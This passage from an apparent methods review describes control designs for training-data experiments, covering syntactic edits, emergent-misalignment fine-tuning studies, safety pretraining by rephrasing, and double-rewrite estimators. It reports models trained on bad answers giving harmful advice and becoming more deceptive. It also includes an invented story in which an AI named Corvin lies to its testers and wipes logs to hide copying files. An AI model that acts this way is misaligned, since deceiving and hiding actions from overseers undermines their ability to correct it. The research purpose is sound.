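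The models were GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), trained on 100 million words of web text with five seeds for each corpus. The outcome measure was the passive drop, which is how much a sentence's log-probability falls when it is changed from active to passive.

To test the effect of frequency, Leong and Linzen deleted sentences from the corpus. The verb "drop" occurred 3,279 times in the active and 1,146 times in the passive. They kept 3,253 active and 18 passive uses, which gave "drop" the same active-to-passive ratio as "last". Across 12 pairs of verbs, edits like this raised the edited verb's passive drop (the fall in score from active to passive) by 2 to 4 points, while other verbs did not change significantly. Leong and Linzen did not replace the deleted sentences. This probably did no harm, because they deleted only a few thousand sentences among millions, and the stable scores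 of the other verbs support that. They advise replacing the text when a filter removes more.

To test the effect of meaning, they took active sentences with "drop" and changed the verb to "last". For example, a sentence about a pilot dropping a bomb into the sea now read "lasted it into the water". To keep the frequency of "last" the same, they deleted an equal number of its original active sentences. When they replaced 70% of these sentences, the passive drop of the edited verbs fell by 2.53 points on average. It fell consistently for "cost" and "resemble" but not for "last", possibly because "last" seldom takes an object, so the rule changed only about 9% of its uses.

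Editing by rule avoids a generator's artifacts but introduces others. The rule did not account for phrasal verbs, so people in the edited corpus are "always lasting off samples" of gluten-free food. Only the edited arm contains such nonsense, so the measured effect may include the effect of seeing a verb in sentences where it makes no sense, as well as the effect of its new meaning.

For a third experiment, Leong and Linzen had the language model GPT-4o write more suitable sentences and put them in every arm. The arms differed in how many of these sentences had an invented verb in place of the original, and in whether the sentences with invented verbs described a strong effect on the object, such as a robbery, or a weak one. GPT-4o's style was therefore nearly the same across the arms.

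Models that had seen the invented verb more often in the active showed a larger passive drop. The effect of meaning was barely significant (p = 0.049) and went against the hypothesis, since the drop was larger after sentences with strong effects. The paper's closing discussion describes this effect in the opposite direction, so the result is weak support for the role of meaning.

### Adding a construction with generated text

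Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, added constructions instead of removing them. They started with the nine BLiMP tests on which GPT-2 Small did worst after training on 100 million tokens of web text. For each test, they replaced 1% of the corpus with documents generated by GPT-OSS 120B, a much larger model. They prompted it to write a natural text in a given genre that used certain words and included a sentence with the target construction. Accuracy rose on eight of the nine tests.

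The million new tokens replaced a million tokens of web text but contained only about 3,000 target sentences, roughly one for every 330 tokens. The rest was ordinary prose in GPT-OSS's style, with a mixture of genres and vocabulary that the researchers had chosen. Renduchintala and Bhatia included a control for these other changes, an arm with 1% "random" synthetic text. Their nine targeted arms can also act as controls for one another, because they all used the same prompt with a different construction filled in. The table gives accuracy on three of the tests, and its fourth column is the average of the eight arms that targeted other constructions.

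| Construction | Web text only | Random generated text | Text for other constructions | Text for this construction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Only" at the start licensing a later "ever" | 20.9% | 17.0% | 34.2% | 69.4% |
| "There" with "every", "each" or "most" | 23.4% | 12.6% | 13.4% | 51.8% |
| "It's herself that Anna blamed" | 37.2% | 44.7% | 40.5% | 78.9% |

On the test with "there", all nine arms whose generated text lacked the construction scored below the model trained on web text alone. Generated text with the construction produced a gain of 28.4 points over web text, which is the figure the paper reports, and 39.2 points over random generated text. Of the gains on the eight tests that improved, six are larger and two are smaller when measured against the random arm.

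The random arm does not seem to be a close match either. On the first test in the table, text written for other constructions gave twice the accuracy of random text. No arm targeted a related test, also about "only" and "ever", but the nine targeted arms scored between 74.0% and 98.4% on it, compared with 66.4% for the random arm. The arm with documents written to include echo questions (such as "You have seen which film?") scored 97.1%.

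Part of the explanation may be that practice on one construction helps with related ones, as Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest. The targeted prompt may also produce more elaborate sentences in general, but this is hard to judge because they don't give the prompt for the random text. Chance probably matters too. They report one score per arm with no spread between seeds, and accuracy on the first test fell from 41.9% to 31.0% when they increased the generated text from 0.01% to 0.1% of the corpus.

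The three gains in the table are between 35 and 39 points even when compared with the text for other constructions, so the target sentences almost certainly matter. A closer control would keep the generated documents and use a rule to scramble only the 3,000 target sentences, as Misra and Mahowald did with AANNs. Both arms would then have the same generator, genres and vocabulary.

### Factors without a fixed form

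All these rules depend on finding the construction reliably. Leong and Linzen checked 500 sentences that their filter had labelled as passive and found 10 mistakes. They also checked 500 likely passives and found that the filter had missed 24. They warn that the missed sentences may be the more complex ones, in which case the filter changes which kinds of passive remain in the corpus as well as how many.

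Researchers can avoid the search by generating a whole corpus from an explicit artificial grammar. But according to *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), they then usually have to choose how often each word and construction occurs, and it is hard to make the result resemble natural language.

Attitudes and intentions are much harder to find by rule than passive constructions. A rule that looks for words such as "lied" or "deceived" would miss deception that a story only implies, like the deleted logs in the earlier example. A longer keyword list would catch more deception but would also remove court reports and spy novels, changing the corpus's subject matter. Nadkarni and colleagues had this problem even with simple facts such as the capital of France.

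A rule can still help if part of the question has a fixed form. To test whether it matters that the deceiver in a story is an AI, an experimenter could replace "the AI" with "the clerk" throughout. The plot and most of the wording would stay the same, but the experimenter would need to check any sentence that now mentions the clerk's training data.

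## Fine-tuning on the same prompts with different answers

A fine-tuning dataset usually pairs each prompt with the answer the model should learn to give. The experimenter can therefore build a control by keeping every prompt and replacing only the answers, so that both arms train on the same topics and kinds of request. This kind of control is much harder to build in pretraining.

Much of the work using this design is about emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. Some researchers have tried to limit it by adding documents in midtraining, but most experiments test which features of the bad examples cause it.

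### Insecure code and its two controls

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the end of humanity. It gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and 6% of the time on 48 preregistered questions.

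Training on any code might have done this, so one of their controls was a set of 6,000 requests answered with secure code. It has the same subject, format and number of examples as the insecure set, but the two sets share less than 5% of their prompts, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). A difference between models trained on the two sets could therefore come from the requests as well as from the security of the code.

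The other control keeps the insecure code but changes the prompts, so that the user asks for it as material for a security course. Both arms train on the same code, so its length, style and quality can't explain a difference in behaviour. The implied intent differs, because the user now gets the flawed code they requested rather than a vulnerability they didn't ask for. With these prompts, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so insecure code alone was not enough to produce it in GPT-4o.

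That result may not hold for other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) repeated the comparison on the open model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. A judge model graded 400 answers from each arm to the same eight questions. The model gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning. Afterward, 1.8 to 5.2% of answers were misaligned in the arms trained on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8.0% in those trained on the teaching version. That is about 7 to 32 misaligned answers per arm, too few to show that the teaching version is worse, but there is no sign of the difference that appeared in GPT-4o.

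Nadaf also used a more sensitive measure. Each test question comes with a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length, and the measure is the log-probability of the misaligned answer minus that of the aligned one. Nadaf computed the first update that each dataset would make to the model's weights, then took the cosine between that update and the direction that increases the measure. A cosine of 1 means that the directions are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Insecure code scored 0.0192, while ordinary harmless chat scored 0.0233. With the chat as a control, insecure code would therefore seem to push the model towards misalignment less than harmless chat does.

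The insecure code dataset had a stronger effect than its matched teaching dataset on 69% of 75 groups of test questions. The average difference was about 7% of the effect the two datasets shared. The implied intent therefore had a small effect, detectable only with the closely matched pair.

### Good and bad answers to the same prompts

In EMERGE, a benchmark for emergent misalignment, Domingues and colleagues kept the prompts and changed the answers, which neither of Betley and colleagues' controls does. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets of bad answers, including wrong legal and medical advice, flattery and invented facts. For 12 of the datasets, the control has the same prompts with good answers. The thirteenth is the insecure code, with secure code as its control. They trained the models to predict only the answers, with the prompts as context.

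The researchers tested every model on eight kinds of misbehaviour, leaving out questions on the subject of its training data. They expressed each change as a share of the room the model had left to get worse:

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

Here r is the rate of misbehaviour. A rise from 60% to 80% is a shift of 0.5, while a rise from 0% to 20% is a shift of 0.2.

The average shift was 0.233 after training on the bad answers and −0.023 after training on the controls. A negative shift means that behaviour improved. The table gives the averages for five of the eight kinds of misbehaviour.

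| Misbehaviour | Shift with bad answers | Shift with control answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 | 0.543 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 | 0.243 |
| Hostility to humans | 0.232 | 0.002 | 0.230 |
| Hallucination | 0.254 | 0.029 | 0.225 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 | 0.063 |

The models trained on good answers did not show the misbehaviour. They would have if the subject matter, the test questions or fine-tuning in general had caused it, so this is strong evidence that the answers are responsible.

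The deception row shows a drawback of using good answers as the control. Fine-tuning on them made the models less deceptive than before, which accounts for about a fifth of the 0.543 difference. Edits that flip a label, such as those to the film reviews, have the same drawback. Comparing the models trained on bad answers with their original versions gives 0.429, which excludes the benefit of the good answers but includes any effect of fine-tuning itself.

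Of the 104 control models, Ministral-3-14B trained on secure code had the largest shift, at 0.275, and no other control exceeded 0.090. Secure code is also the only control that shares just the domain and format of its counterpart, and Domingues and colleagues accept that training on code in general may explain part of that model's shift. Chance may also explain some of it, because they trained each model only once on each dataset. According to the paper's main text, each control shares its counterpart's seed, but according to an appendix, the seeds differ. Random variation between training runs affects the average over all 104 pairs much less than it affects any single pair.

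The choice of test questions also affects what these comparisons can detect. On Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the average rate of misaligned answers after training on insecure code rounds to zero, which fits the low rates Nadaf found. But Domingues and colleagues measured a shift of 0.18 in discrimination after the same training when they used their own, wider set of questions. An experimenter who used only the eight questions would probably have concluded that insecure code had no effect on these models.

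### What matched prompts leave unmatched

In the formula for the average treatment effect, c stands for everything about the slice except the target factor. That includes the prompt, but also the answer's length, tone and quality, which depend on who wrote the answer and with what instructions.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) gives an example from a set of bad medical advice. The user asks whether a new exercise routine and dietary supplements affect eligibility to donate blood. The answer is that both disqualify a donor immediately and that the user should avoid both for at least six months. A correct answer would probably be that it depends on the supplement, with a suggestion to ask the blood service. It might also be longer, more hedged and less abrupt. A model trained on thousands of answers like the bad one could learn false confidence as well as incorrect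 medical advice.

If the good answers are longer, one pass through each set gives the two arms the same number of answers but different numbers of answer tokens. Nadaf describes a case in which length produced a misleading result. In Rao and colleagues (2026), models trained on safe answers seemed to become immune to misalignment, but the immunity disappeared once the researchers matched the answers for length.

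Fine-tuning on bad answers may also make a model less capable in general. Some tests in EMERGE count wrong answers as misbehaviour, so a model that had only forgotten facts would score as more misaligned. Domingues and colleagues therefore measured capability separately. Ministral-3-14B had by far the largest average shift, at 0.565. It also lost 6.7 points on capability tests, and its share of coherent answers fell by 23 points. But Gemma-3-4B lost almost as much capability, 5.9 points, and its shift was only 0.217, so lost capability is unlikely to fully explain the shifts.

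The severity of the bad answers also affects how closely they match the good ones. Some of the datasets come in overt and subtle versions, and Domingues and colleagues chose the overt ones as the most likely to cause emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice would probably be closer in tone to good advice, but its effect might be harder to detect. The match can also be weaker if, for example, people wrote the good answers and a language model wrote the bad ones, because a language model can pass on traits to a model trained on its text even when the text is unrelated to those traits.

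### Splitting the data by length and syntax

One way to test whether a difference such as length matters is to split the data by it and repeat the comparison in each part. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) did this in *When Thinking Backfires*, which studies a related problem: fine-tuning on mathematics can make models comply with more harmful requests.

GPT-4o-mini edited worked solutions to school mathematics problems in two ways. One version added careless habits, such as vague justification or reliance on a familiar pattern, and the other removed them. The instructions for both were to make minimal changes and keep the same final answer. The two arms therefore had the same questions, the same editor and solutions of similar length. Because both versions were edited, traces of editing are not confined to one arm.

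Across eight models, the rate of harmful compliance rose by an average of 14.9 points after training on the careless solutions and 1.8 points after training on the cleaned ones. The control mattered most for Mixtral-8x7B, whose rate rose by 36.0 points with the careless solutions and 29.2 points with the cleaned ones. Without the control, the 36.0-point rise would have looked like a large effect of careless reasoning.

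Yan and colleagues then split the training solutions by four features and fine-tuned again on each part. The table gives the percentage-point difference in the rate of harmful compliance between the careless and cleaned arms.

| Feature of the solutions | Difference, low values | Difference, high values |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of sentence structure | 25.7 | 26.1 |
| Density of formal connecting words | 28.1 | 23.9 |
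| Share of long words | 21.1 | 29.4 |
| Word count | 26.4 | 28.7 |

The difference between the arms is large in every part. Length has little influence, since the rate within the careless arm was 66.6% with short solutions and 70.5% with long ones. A slight mismatch in length can't account for a difference of more than 26 points between the arms if going from short to long solutions adds only about 4. The features do have some effect, though. The paper puts the variation within each arm at 1–2%, but its own figures vary by up to 7 points.

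Splitting can test only one feature at a time, and only features that somebody has thought to measure. Tone was not one of the four features, and splitting by tone would not have helped in this study. The instructions for the careless version gave overconfidence as an example of what to add, so a confident tone was part of the target factor.

In another control, Yan and colleagues kept the story in each mathematics problem but replaced the question with one whose answer the model could copy from the story. For a problem about Natalia selling clips to her friends, the new question was what she sold. Training on the new questions lowered harmful compliance by 0.05 points on average, while training on the original problems raised it by 5.27 points. The researchers conclude that the reasoning caused the rise. But the original answers include the working and the control answers are single short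 sentences, so the two sets also differ in length.

### Changing the format and keeping the content

Many datasets have only one format and can't be split by format, so Li and colleagues converted datasets from one format to another. They rewrote bad medical advice as programming tasks, and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. They also used a set of unpopular aesthetic preferences. One answer in it expresses a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. In the programming version, the user asks for a function that returns a favourite kind of music, and the function returns the same sentence.

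Changing the format lowered the rate of misalignment for every model and dataset tested, by an average of 52.5%. Li and colleagues conclude that advice data causes more misalignment than code data because it is closer to the test questions. To support this, they used the original model's internal activations to measure the distance between each test prompt and the training data. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and misalignment was −0.73, so the models tended to misbehave more on prompts that resembled their training data.

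Another reason to match prompts is that the two training sets are then about equally far from any test question. A control with different prompts may be further away, so it could look harmless partly because the test is less sensitive to it. Betley and colleagues' control might have this problem, since its teaching requests change only the prompts.

The conversions changed some of the content, though. In one example, the original code checks web addresses with a faulty pattern and makes no comment on it. The advice version tells the user that the fault is fine and that correcting it would be "unnecessary fussiness". Discouraging a fix is more openly bad than failing to make one, so some of the apparent effect of format may come from making the bad behaviour more explicit.

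### Harmless but crude answers

Bostock's (2025) *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* tested something closer to tone by training on about 200 scatological answers. Domingues and colleagues describe the individual examples as innocuous but list the dataset among those that cause emergent misalignment. They say the same of Woodruff's (2025) dataset of unpopular aesthetic preferences.

If crude language can cause misalignment without any harmful content, then harmful answers that are also ruder than their controls could cause it through their tone, their content, or both. It is hard to say how much this matters in practice. Bostock's dataset is far smaller than the 4,000 examples that Domingues and colleagues required for their main experiments, so EMERGE does not compare crude answers with harmful ones. A direct test would use three sets of answers to the same prompts: polite and harmless,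 crude and harmless, and crude and harmful. Comparing the two crude sets would show the effect of the harm with the tone held fixed.

Whether to hold tone fixed depends partly on why emergent misalignment happens. Nadaf favours the explanation that fine-tuning shifts the model's internal representation of who is writing. Someone who answers polite questions with toilet humour may also tend to give reckless advice, so training on either kind of answer could shift that representation in the same direction. In that case crudeness is one of the causes under study, and matching on tone removes part of the effect. Matching is still necessary to test whether harmful advice has an effect of its own, but a developer who wants to know which data to avoid may prefer to leave the tone as it is.

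### When good answers do not exist

Sometimes nobody has written good answers to the prompts in the slice. Nadaf had this problem when testing whether bad data from several domains causes more misalignment than the same amount from one. The slice contained about 230,000 answer tokens of insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and bad advice on extreme sports. Nadaf matched the arms by number of answer tokens rather than by number of examples, because the average answer in one domain was more than twice as long as in another.

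Any varied mixture might have some effect, so Nadaf also trained the model on a benign mixture with the same number of domains, answer tokens and training steps. Secure code and good medical advice replaced their bad counterparts. There were no benign financial or sports datasets of comparable origin. Nadaf chose not to write any, because new text would have had a different author and might have been benign to a different degree, and either difference could have affected the result. Two sets of harmless technical questions and answers replaced the financial and sports data instead.

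The main outcome was the rise in the log-probability of misaligned answers to unrelated questions. Nadaf reports it in nats, where a rise of 1 nat multiplies a probability by about 2.7. The bad mixture produced a rise of 128.2 nats and the benign mixture 115.2. The difference is 13.013 nats, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 17.5. This difference makes a misaligned answer as a whole about 450,000 times more probable. In a hypothetical 100-token answer, it would make each token about 14% more probable.

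So about 90% of the rise also occurred with harmless data. Without the benign mixture, one might have attributed all 128 nats to the bad advice. Both mixtures also made the aligned answers more probable, and Nadaf could not identify why. Subtracting this second rise leaves a difference of only 6.3 nats between the mixtures. The judge model separated the mixtures much more clearly, rating 26.9% of answers as misaligned after the bad mixture and 1.0% after the benign one.

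Nadaf argues that this control has to match the slice in variety, amount and harmlessness, but need not match it in topic. Such a control is enough to show that variety alone does not cause judged misalignment. The figure of 13 nats is less certain, because half of the benign mixture answers technical questions instead of requests for financial or sports advice. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such a change of format can alter how strongly training affects the test questions.

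A language model could have written good answers to the original financial and sports prompts. These would have matched the bad answers in topic and format but had a different author, which was Nadaf's concern. If the same model also rewrote the bad answers, both sets would have the same author, but the experiment would then measure the effect of the rewritten slice, which might differ from that of the original.

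## Neutral rewrites and the side effects of rewriting

A minimal edit often leaves part of the target factor in the document. A neutral rewrite can remove the factor throughout, but the language model that writes it usually has to reword most of the sentences, which also introduces the model's own style into the control. Researchers can rewrite the slice too, so that both sides of the comparison share that style, but this only works under certain conditions.

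### Instructing the rewriter and filtering the results

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo et al., 2025) defines the model's task as turning each document x into a version y that passes a test h, so that h(y) = 1, while keeping the distance Δ(x, y) as small as possible. For a neutral rewrite, h checks that the target factor is gone, and Δ measures everything else that changed. In the paper's experiments, the rewriter is a prompted model, so nothing guarantees that the distance is minimal.

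The prompt has to name what to remove and what to keep. For the stories about deceptive AIs, it might tell the model to rewrite each story so that honesty does not come up, to keep the characters, events, length and narrator's voice, and not to correct mistakes or add a moral. Take this invented story:

> The testers asked Corvin if it had touched the backup server. It said no. That was a lie, it had been copying files there since tuesday and had wiped the logs so nobody would notice. Priya only found out because the disk filled up. She was furious and honestly I dont blame her.

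A neutral rewrite might read:

> The testers had asked Corvin to copy files to the backup server. It had been doing so since Tuesday and had cleared the old logs to save space. Priya stepped in when the disk filled up. She was annoyed, which was understandable.

The rewrite removes the lie, the discovery and the motive for deleting the logs, which changing a word or two would not achieve. But it also corrects "tuesday" and "dont", drops the narrator's "I", and is a fifth shorter. Priya is calmer too, though it's debatable whether that is an off-target change, because the lie is what made her furious.

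The experimenter then filters out rewrites that failed. *LLM in the Loop* (2025), which pairs hate speech with detoxified versions, scores rewrites on whether they remove the harmful language, keep the meaning, and read naturally. *AMEND* (2026) generates several versions of each sentence and has a separate critic score each of these qualities before choosing one. It also describes an earlier system, DetoxLLM, that identifies texts that can't be detoxified without losing meaning. Such texts fail the overlap requirement, because no version exists with the factor removed and the rest unchanged.

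Even people find it hard to judge whether a rewrite is faithful to the original. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 81.8% of rewrites consistent with the original, but their agreement was only 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If one reader decided which rewrites to keep, the selection would therefore be partly arbitrary.

The rewriter may also refuse to rewrite the worst documents. The model used in *LLM in the Loop* at first produced nothing for 4,103 texts, and a different prompt recovered only 474 of them. The final dataset has 8,276 pairs, so if there were no other losses, about 30% of the texts never got a rewrite. An experimenter should drop the originals of the refused texts from the slice too, because otherwise the slice would contain the most extreme documents with no counterparts in the control. The experiment then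 measures the effect of the milder documents only.

A filter also needs the right definition of the target factor. One rewrite in *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) replaces a slur for Jewish people with "the Jews" but keeps the claim that they have taken control. This rewrite succeeds if the target factor is offensive wording, but if the target is the conspiracy theory, it removes almost nothing, and a filter based on toxic words would let it through.

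### Rephrasing harmful web pages instead of deleting them

Some researchers have rewritten pretraining data to make models safer, though they did not design the rewrites as controls. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on web pages and other text. Two automatic classifiers scored each page from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and the researchers used the higher score, which catches more harmful pages but also flags more harmless ones.

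In one arm they kept only pages that scored 0. In the next they added pages that scored 1 to 3, rephrased by Llama 3.1 8B. They then turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request, and finally turned those dialogues into educational articles.

Every model went through the same instruction tuning, which included safety training, and then fine-tuning on school mathematics, which tends to weaken the effects of safety training. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the models complied with afterwards, along with their average score on nine standard benchmarks.

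| Pretraining data | Attack success | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All pages, unchanged | 38.8% | 42.8% |
| Only pages scored 0 | 43.8% | 42.7% |
| Pages scored 0 and rephrased pages | 33.6% | 43.5% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% | not given |
| The same, with refusals and moral education | 20.0% | 42.9% |

Deleting the harmful pages made the model easier to attack. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model that has never seen unsafe material does not learn how to respond to it. Adding the rephrased pages lowered attack success by 10.2 points compared with deletion and by 5.2 points compared with the unchanged pages.

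These arms do not separate the loss of harmful content from the change in style. Llama was prompted to turn each page into something like a podcast, a textbook chapter, a talk, a children's video or a conversation between a parent and child, written for middle school students and with a warning next to every sensitive idea. One original is a web page about a postcard of a lynching, with a copyright line and an empty comment section. In the rephrased version, a child asks a parent about the picture, and the parent explains racism.

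The rephrased pages therefore differ from the originals in genre, audience, author and tidiness as well as in their attitude to harm. They also aren't strictly neutral, because they add disapproval, much as flipping a label adds the opposite opinion. The comparison with the score-0 arm has a different problem, because the rephrased pages bring back the sensitive topics and introduce the classroom style at the same time.

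Two further arms would help. In one, Llama would turn harmless pages into the same podcasts and parent-child conversations. If that also lowered attack success, the format or the generator would be at least partly responsible. In the other, Llama would rephrase the harmful pages in the same formats but without the warnings, to show what the warnings contribute.

In a later experiment, described in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers introduced the rephrased pages and refusals at the start of pretraining, after 20% or 60% of the tokens, or never. Until then the model saw only safe data. With ordinary sampling, the models that never saw the interventions were the least safe before instruction tuning, and those that first saw them after 20% or 60% of the tokens were the safest.

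Starting earlier meant training on more synthetic text, as Sam and colleagues acknowledge. But the earliest start was not the safest, so the amount of synthetic text can't be the whole explanation. The experiment can't separate the effect of that text's style from the effect of its content, because every arm that received one also received the other. It also shows that the slice and its control should enter training at the same point.

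The two experiments gave conflicting results on whether rephrasing preserves facts that deletion loses. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, Sam and colleagues' model scored 12.7% with the interventions from the start and 6.0% without them. In Maini and colleagues' earlier experiment, the corresponding scores were 33.3% and 34.6%.

Jiang and colleagues tested this more directly with 10,000 invented company descriptions. The name of each company's incoming chief executive and a short text about that person were private, and everything else was public. They fine-tuned small Gemini models on the raw descriptions, on a version redacted by a commercial service, and on a version with the private details rewritten by a language model. They then asked the models for both the private and the public facts.

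| Training data | Correct on public facts | Correct on private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The rewriting removed the target factor completely and preserved far more of the other content than redaction did. But accuracy on public facts was about a fifth lower than with the raw data. The rewriter may have dropped some of the facts or reworded them in a way that made them harder to learn. An arm with rewritten descriptions that still contained the private names would have shown whether rewriting alone causes the loss.

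### Changes that nobody requested

Asking a language model for light edits does not keep its rewrite close to the original. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays on self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021 and revised after an expert commented on their drafts. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to three language models (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku) with various instructions.

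Even when instructed to make minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40 to 87% and cut pronouns by 31 to 56%. The students' own revisions typically changed each word class by less than 5%. One student had argued that America was not ready for self-driving cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. When Claude Haiku edited the essay for grammar, it changed the reason to the drawbacks not outweighing the benefits.

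The models also changed the essays in a common direction, while the students' revisions varied in direction. For a training experiment, this matters more than the size of any one change. Random changes would largely average out over thousands of documents, but when the rewrites share a pattern, such as fewer pronouns and more adjectives, nearly all of them shift the trained model the same way.

Some of these shifts could be mistaken for the effect of a target factor. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025), classifiers predicted authors' traits from their writing. After a language model had rewritten the texts, the classifiers labelled the authors as Democrats more often, even when they were Republicans. The pattern was similar when the prompt asked only for grammar corrections. Rewriting a slice of partisan articles to remove one claim could therefore also shift their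 apparent politics.

It is less clear how much such changes affect a trained model. *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting* (2026) measures this for a small classifier trained on either students' posts or rewrites of them, and tested on original posts. Training on rewrites made with the paper's own method lowered the classifier's score by at most 1.8 points. When the task was to identify a post's subject, all but one of the rewriting methods gave scores within 0.3 points of those from the original posts. The methods differed most on detecting confusion, which students express largely through tone.

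This suggests that rewriting does little harm when the outcome depends on content and more when it depends on tone. Misbehaviour may depend on both, because crude but harmless answers can cause emergent misalignment. The one relevant result for a model that generates text comes from *Detoxification for LLM*, in which GPT2-XL used far fewer toxic words after training on a detoxified corpus but also gave somewhat shorter responses to toxic prompts. Perhaps the model had less to write once it stopped replying with insults, or perhaps it learned brevity from the rewriter's text. Comparing the model before and after training can't distinguish between these explanations.

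Rewritten text can keep traces of its human author. Jiang and colleagues detoxified 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much racist and obscene content, and fine-tuned a Gemini model on the result. A detector failed to recognise 31% of the tuned model's responses as machine-written, compared with 4% before tuning. But even a faithful paraphrase can carry hidden traits of the model that wrote it.

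### Rewriting a text twice

RATE, a method Reber and colleagues developed for reward models, deals with off-target changes by rewriting each text a second time. It measures the effect of a text attribute on a reward model's scores, not on a model trained on the text.

Let R(y) be the grade for a text y, and let w be 1 if the text has the attribute and 0 if it lacks it. Re(y, 0) is a rewrite of y without the attribute, and Re(y, 1) is a rewrite with it. GPT-4o wrote the rewrites, with an instruction to change nothing else. There are three ways to estimate the effect of the attribute:

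- **Naive:** the average of R(y) over texts with the attribute, minus the average of R(y) over texts without it.
- **Single rewrite:** for each text with the attribute, R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)), averaged over the texts.
- **Double rewrite:** for each text with the attribute, R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)), averaged over the texts.

For texts that start without the attribute, the rewrites go in the opposite order, and the overall estimate is a weighted average of the two groups' estimates. Only the double-rewrite estimator does not use the grades of the original texts.

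Reber and colleagues tested the estimators on an attribute that should have no effect, which was whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. GPT-4o corrected the typos without being asked. One altered review began "It wsa great to see smoe of" and praised several old film stars. The rewrite began "Great to see some of", and the second rewrite restored the opening "It" but not the typos. The three versions received these grades:

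| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

The single-rewrite estimate for this review is −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which suggests that the reward model penalizes reviews that start with a vowel, when it only penalizes typos. The double-rewrite estimate is −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, which is correct. Over the whole dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

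They also ran a test without artificial typos. They used a sentiment classifier in place of the reward model and estimated the effect of a review's length, which should be close to zero. They then selected reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. The naive estimate changed substantially as this correlation grew, the single-rewrite estimate drifted slightly below zero, and the double-rewrite estimate did not change.

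The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the off-target changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. GPT-4o need not make the same changes every time, but it must be equally likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute and when it removes it. The second is that the grade is a sum of two parts:

R = f(w, z) + g(ξ)

Here z stands for properties that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and ξ for properties that it may change, such as typos. This assumption would fail if, for example, the reward model penalized typos in cheerful reviews but not in angry ones.

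Write ξ′ for the changeable properties after one rewrite and ξ″ for the same properties after two. For a text with the attribute, the estimates are then

single = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + g(ξ) − g(ξ′)

double = f(1, z) − f(0, z) + g(ξ″) − g(ξ′)

The first two terms are the effect of the attribute. In the single-rewrite estimate, g(ξ) comes from the original author and g(ξ′) from GPT-4o, so they need not cancel. In the double-rewrite estimate, both come from GPT-4o, and by the first assumption they are equal on average.

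Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions, the double-rewrite estimate is correct on average if the grades are bounded and the texts are independent draws from one population. Its typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of texts, so four times as many texts halve it. They present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, but don't prove that real rewriters meet them.

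Rewriting twice also tests whether the rewriter changes only the intended attribute. If it did, the second rewrite would return the grades to their original values. When the researchers changed the sentiment of answers from a chat dataset and then changed it back, the distribution of grades had shifted, so the rewriter must have changed something else.

### Three arms for a training experiment

The same idea suggests a design for training data interventions. This design is an extrapolation from RATE, and no published study appears to have tried it.

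The experimenter trains one arm on the original slice, one on neutral rewrites of the slice, and one on the neutral rewrites with the target factor put back. For the story about Corvin, the restored version might read:

> The testers asked Corvin whether it had copied files to the backup server. It lied and said that it had not. It had been copying them since Tuesday and had cleared the logs to hide this. Priya found out when the disk filled up, and she was understandably annoyed.

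The restored and neutral stories share a generator, correct spelling and a calm tone, and differ in whether Corvin lies. The original and restored stories both contain the lie, but differ in everything that rewriting changed. Suppose the arms come out as follows, with invented figures:

| Training documents | Misbehaviour (invented) |
|---|---|
| Original stories | 24% |
| Neutral rewrites | 15% |
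| Restored stories | 21% |

The usual comparison, between the original stories and the neutral rewrites, gives 9 points. The third arm splits this into two parts:

original − neutral = (restored − neutral) + (original − restored)

9 = 6 + 3

Deception accounts for 6 points. The other 3 come from features of the original wording that rewriting removed, perhaps the narrator's informal tone. Rewriting can also hide an effect. If the original stories and the neutral rewrites both gave 20% and the restored stories gave 26%, the usual comparison would show no effect, even though deception added 6 points.

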